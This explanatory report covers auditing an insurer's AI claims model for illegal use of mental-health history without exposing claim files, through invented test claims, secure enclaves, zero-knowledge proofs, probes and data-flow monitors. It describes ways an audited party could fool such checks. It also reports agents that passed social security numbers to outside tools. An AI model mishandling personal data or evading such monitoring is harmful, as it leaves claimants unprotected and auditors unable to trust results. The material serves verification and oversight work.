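An auditor who receives only a verdict also can't check the steps behind it, as they could with the file, and has to take the insurer's word for it. An insurer that computes its own verdict is auditing itself, unless a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof can show that the agreed test ran on the real file.

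## Checking compliance while the inputs stay hidden

An auditor who is not allowed to open the claim files can test the model on invented claims, or have an agreed test run on the real files without seeing them. Invented claims require the least technical setup and zero-knowledge proofs the most. The extra setup mainly reduces how much the auditor has to trust the insurer being audited.

### Invented claims

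Suppose the auditor invents 300 injury claims and writes eight versions of each. The amount is 9,900 or 10,100 euros, the documents agree or contradict each other, and one medical letter mentions either past treatment for depression or a broken wrist. Because the auditor wrote the files, the auditor also knows what the policy requires for each:

| Amount | Documents | Required answer, whichever remark the letter contains |
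|---|---|---|
| 9,900 euros | Agree | PAY |
| 9,900 euros | Contradict each other | REVIEW |
| 10,100 euros | Agree | REVIEW |
| 10,100 euros | Contradict each other | REVIEW |

The 2,400 answers test both whether the model's decisions match the rule and whether the depression influences them. If the depression pushes the model toward REVIEW, the printed answer can show this only in the first row, because the rule already requires REVIEW in the others. For those rows, the auditor has to compare the gap between the two logits. The auditor should also vary file length independently, in case the model relies on it.

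This test uses no claimant's data, so anyone can see all of it and other auditors can repeat it. But the auditor has to trust that the insurer ran the test on the model that handles real claims. An insurer that recognised the invented claims could send them to a more compliant model. This would be harder if the auditor, with the agreement of someone senior at the insurer, mixed the invented claims into the ordinary queue.

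Invented files may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the test results. Casper and colleagues warn that the results of such tests depend on how evaluators design the inputs, and that test data can reinforce a dataset's biases. If a language model writes the letters, it will probably mention depression in a clear sentence, whereas a real letter may contain only "F32.1", the diagnosis code for a moderate depressive episode. A model that reacts to the code but not to the sentence would then pass the test. The insurer can help make the invented files more realistic without disclosing a real one, by telling the auditor how long its files are, how many are scans and which codes are common.

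### The insurer runs the test

Using real files avoids the problem of test files that don't resemble real claims, but someone with permission to read the files has to prepare the test. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor writes a script and draws claim numbers at random. An employee of the insurer marks every passage that reveals a mental-health history, the script replaces each one with a neutral passage of the same length, and the model answers both versions. The auditor receives only totals. For example, out of 2,500 claims, 22 answers might change from REVIEW to PAY when the history is removed, and 3 might change the other way.

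If the insurer reports them honestly, these totals are better evidence than results on invented claims, because they measure the effect on the insurer's own files. But the insurer could leave out awkward claims, mark passages carelessly, run a different model or misreport the results. The auditor can catch carelessness by adding 100 invented claims with known results to the batch and having a second person re-mark 50 of the files. An insurer determined to cheat would get past both checks, because it can tell which claims are invented.

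Totals can also reveal information about a single claim. If the insurer reports 25 changed answers among 2,500 claims, and later 26 among the same claims plus Ms Brandt's, the auditor learns that her answer changed and therefore that her file mentions mental health. The insurer and the auditor should agree on a list of totals before the first run and refuse later additions.

### A secure enclave

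A secure enclave can run the test and report the results instead of the insurer. It is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. When it starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The auditor and the insurer each compare this signed statement, called an attestation, with the program they agreed on. The insurer then sends in its model and its encrypted files, the program decrypts them inside, and only the agreed totals come out. Probes and patches can run there too, so nobody outside receives activations that they could use to reconstruct a file.

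McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe an arrangement like this for AI laboratories. They write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used Tinfoil's service to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, while a tool copied out its activations. The enclave's reported overhead was 33 to 38%.

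Most of this overhead arises because the tool can't run while the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions, a method such systems normally use to save time. Without replay, the main processor has to send each instruction separately, and the enclave encrypts the traffic between the two chips. However, the reported percentage compares the enclave with an unprotected machine also running without replay. In the detailed timings, ordinary serving took 0.445 seconds and the full set-up inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. That is still practical for an audit of a few thousand claims.

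In this design, the enclave keeps the laboratory's weights and the auditor's test secret. It could protect the insurer's claim files in the same way, as long as the agreed program doesn't release too much. For example, a program that printed every claimant's probe score would disclose health information without breaking any of the enclave's rules.

The auditor no longer has to take the insurer's word for what ran, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak secrets. Song proposes a rival method, but *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that the security of enclaves may not always hold in practice. Someone must also hold the decryption keys. In a discussion of confidential inference,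 Anthropic says that its key server ultimately determines which environments count as trusted, and that the company is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and manage independent key servers. The insurer's auditor should ask for an independent key server.

Attestation also helps with provenance. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how verified inference could let an auditor check whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version.

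An attestation identifies the program but not the files that the insurer fed into it, and the insurer could supply cleaned-up copies. To prevent this, the insurer can publish a fingerprint computed from each file and a secret random number on the day the claim arrives. If the fingerprint didn't include the random number, an auditor could test guesses at the diagnosis against it, as with recorded activations. The enclave checks every file against its fingerprint, and the auditor draws the sample from the published list. Ms Brandt can ask the insurer for her file and its number and check the fingerprint herself.

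The test still requires marking the passages about mental health. A language model inside the enclave could do this without any person reading the files. But it might miss a diagnosis code such as "F32.1". The diagnosis would then appear in both the original and the edited file, and the test would find no effect.

### A zero-knowledge proof

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer either. The party that runs the computation also produces a proof, a file that others can check. Producing a valid proof for a false result is practically impossible, and checking the proof reveals nothing about the parts of the computation that party keeps secret.

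Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, presents a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, which binds it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove for each reply that this model produced it. The tests used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

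| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof without a graphics chip | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |
| Graphics-chip time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

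This is rapid progress. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). *Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, calculates that FlashProve needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token, while the earlier zkLLM needed 30.2 trillionths on an older chip.

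An overhead of roughly 70 to 95 times would seriously burden a company that had to prove every reply, but an audit needs only a sample. Testing 2,500 pairs of files takes 5,000 runs. At 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could prove them in about 13 hours, and one computer with 24 threads could check them in about a day. File length is a bigger problem, because Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, and the insurer's files can have 5,000.

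FlashProve also hides the wrong thing for this audit. The auditor must not see the prompt, which in Ms Brandt's case is her file, but FlashProve hides the weights. Its verifier is the user who sent the prompt and appears to need it to check the proof. Merbaum and colleagues built a system, also called Maverick, with a mode that hides the prompt from the server, but the insurer's server already has the file. Song's proposal would hide system prompts, written reasoning and activations, but its verifier also needs the request.

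In principle, the file can stay hidden from the verifier. With *EZKL*, an open-source library, a company can prove that a public neural network gave a certain output for secret data. The insurer would have to prove that the model matching one published fingerprint answered REVIEW when given the file matching another. Without the file's fingerprint, the proof would show only that some file leads to REVIEW.

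The proof could also cover a probe that the two sides committed to beforehand, and reveal only whether the score exceeded the threshold. This would add little computation, because a linear probe on 10,000 numbers needs 10,000 multiplications, while the model needs billions. A counterfactual test would need a second proof for the edited file and another showing that the two files differ only in the marked passages. FlashProve would need to be extended to support all of this.

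Song points out that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, while production systems calculate in floating point, which rounds differently. The two can diverge on long inputs and when two answers have nearly equal scores. If the scores for PAY and REVIEW differed by only 0.01, the insurer's system might answer REVIEW and the integer version PAY, leaving an honest insurer with no valid proof. Claimants are most likely to dispute close decisions, so these mismatches matter more for an audit than their rarity suggests. The insurer could avoid the problem by using the integer version to decide claims.

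Song instead proposes checking random samples of the computation that actually ran, to catch providers who save money by, for instance, substituting a smaller model. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. The method also isn't meant to catch small tampering by a provider who has already paid for the full computation. An insurance auditor has to worry about such tampering, because an insurer that tampers with one decision isn't trying to save computing time.

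Even with a complete proof, the auditor has to trust the software that checks it. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match, so a person has to compare them.

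### A correctly run test can measure the wrong thing

Enclaves and proofs can establish that the agreed test ran on the agreed files, but not that the test measures compliance. If the two sides agree on a probe that detects mentions of depression, a proof will show only how many files mention depression. If their script leaves prescriptions in the files, the test will miss any diagnosis the model inferred from them.

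Estimating the violation rate shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose an enclave runs a probe on 10,000 decisions and reports 288 flags, a flag rate of 2.88%. If p is the share of decisions that violate the policy, the flags consist of detected violations and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

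With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, p is 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1.0%. Small changes in specificity alter this considerably:

| Specificity | Estimated violation rate | Estimated violations among 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.43% | 43 |
| 98.0% | 1.00% | 100 |
| 98.5% | 1.56% | 156 |

At a specificity of 97.12%, false alarms would explain all 288 flags. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.13%.

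The auditor can't rely on invented files to measure the probe's specificity, because the probe will probably make fewer mistakes on tidy text than on real letters. If its specificity were 99% on invented files but 97.5% on real ones, the auditor would estimate a violation rate of 2.1% instead of 0.43%, and accuse the insurer of nearly five times as many violations as it committed. So someone has to read real claims, mark the passages about mental health and run edited copies to find out which decisions broke the rule.

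Measuring the specificity to within half a percentage point requires about 3,000 compliant claims, and the estimated violation rate could still lie anywhere between 0.43 and 1.56%. It would be better to check all 288 flagged claims and 1,000 drawn at random from the others. Suppose 90 of the flagged claims and one of the 1,000 are violations. The usual 95% interval for the total is then about 90 to 144 violations, or 0.9 to 1.4% of all decisions. This method requires reading fewer than half as many claims and needs no assumption about the probe's accuracy.

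### Following the data instead

Some violations are visible without testing the model's reasoning, because the data goes somewhere it shouldn't. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2026) built AudAgent, a monitor that checks an AI agent's data flows against a written privacy policy. Several language models first translate the policy into entries that each list a type of data, the conditions for collecting it, the permitted purpose and recipients, and how long the company may keep it. The models vote to reduce errors. A program on the user's device then looks for personal data in everything that enters or leaves the agent, and compares each flow with the entries.

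Using this tool, Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies lack explicit safeguards for social security numbers. Many agents, including some powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process these numbers through outside tools.

A similar monitor on the insurer's system could raise an alarm if an agent sent a medical letter to an outside translation service, something no probe for depression would detect. It could also check whether redaction had removed the diagnosis before the file reached the model. The auditor would need to see only the alarms, but the insurer would have to show that the monitor was running and could recognise medical information in scans and codes.

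The monitor can't show how the model uses data it properly receives. Ms Brandt's letter arrives with her claim, the model answers with one word, and nothing goes to an outsider. Every flow complies with the policy, even if the answer depended on her depression. The auditor still needs the edited file to check whether it did.

### When a court may read the file

Some of these difficulties disappear if the person who judges the case is allowed to read the evidence. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the credit agency invoked trade secrecy.

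The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which a test with counterfactual inputs measures.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see.

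The ruling doesn't give a private auditor the same access. It also applies only to decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The insurer might argue that sending a claim to a human adjuster is not such a decision. But where the ruling applies, the insurer can't end the dispute just by declaring the information confidential. A court could compare Ms Brandt's documents with the model's answers and notice, for example, that the model had misread a date.

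### An audit plan for the insurer

An enclave is currently the most practical way to test the real files, because FlashProve does not accept files this long and does not hide them from the verifier. The plan combines the enclave with invented claims and an independent reader, such as a doctor bound by professional secrecy.

1. The insurer and the auditor define a violation before any test. They decide whether prescriptions and diagnosis codes count as mental-health history, and how large a change in the gap counts as use if the answer stays the same. They also set a pass mark. For example, the insurer passes if the whole 95% interval for the share of decisions that the history changed lies below 0.5%, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes 0.5%, the reader checks more claims.

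2. The insurer publishes a fingerprint of each model version and of each incoming file. For every decision it stores the model version, the instructions, the two logits and any random numbers used in sampling. It also keeps old versions of the model, so that an auditor can test the one that decided a given claim.

3. A data-flow monitor checks what reaches the model and what leaves it. If redaction is supposed to remove mental-health information, the reader searches a random sample of redacted files for what it missed, including prescriptions.

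4. The auditor puts the 2,400 invented claims through the ordinary queue. Extra versions vary the clinic, the position of the remark and the wording of the diagnosis. If the model often breaks the rule on these claims, the insurer fixes it before anyone reads real files.

5. The auditor tests the probes on copies of the model with and without a planted penalty for psychiatric patients. A method that fails here plays no further part in the audit.

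6. The enclave runs the chosen probe on the year's 10,000 decisions. The reader then receives all the flagged claims mixed with 1,000 others, without knowing which are which. She marks each reference to mental health and an unrelated passage of similar length, such as a street name. The enclave reruns the original file, a copy with the history replaced and a copy with the unrelated passage replaced. It releases the number of answers that changed in each direction, separately for flagged and unflagged claims. With the result calculated above, 0.9 to 1.4%, the insurer would fail.

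7. For the same claims, the reader records the amount and whether the documents contradict each other. The enclave compares her notes with the model's answers and reports how many claims the model wrongly paid and how many it wrongly sent to review. This catches misread dates and amounts. A second reader repeats 100 of the claims, because people also disagree about what counts as a contradiction.

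8. Where prescriptions or other proxies make the edited files ambiguous, the auditor tests the model's internals inside the enclave. The program applies the midpoint edit for depression, and the same edit along random directions for comparison. The auditor chooses the layers and the expected effect in advance and reports an unchanged answer as inconclusive.

9. With Ms Brandt's written consent, the reader replaces the doctor's remark in her file, and the enclave runs the version of the model that handled her claim. If the gap falls from 0.8 to −0.2, the answer changes to PAY and the auditor can report that the remark changed the decision. If it falls only to 0.3, the answer stays REVIEW but the model still broke the policy. If it doesn't move, the remark had no measurable effect, and the auditor goes on to test the prescription as in step 8. The reader also checks whether her invoices really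 contradict each other, since Ms Brandt may have a valid complaint even if her depression had no effect.

10. The auditor publishes the tests, the totals with their intervals, the reader's qualifications and the hardware on which the result depends. The insurer repeats step 4 after every change to the model or its instructions, and steps 6 and 7 at least once a year.
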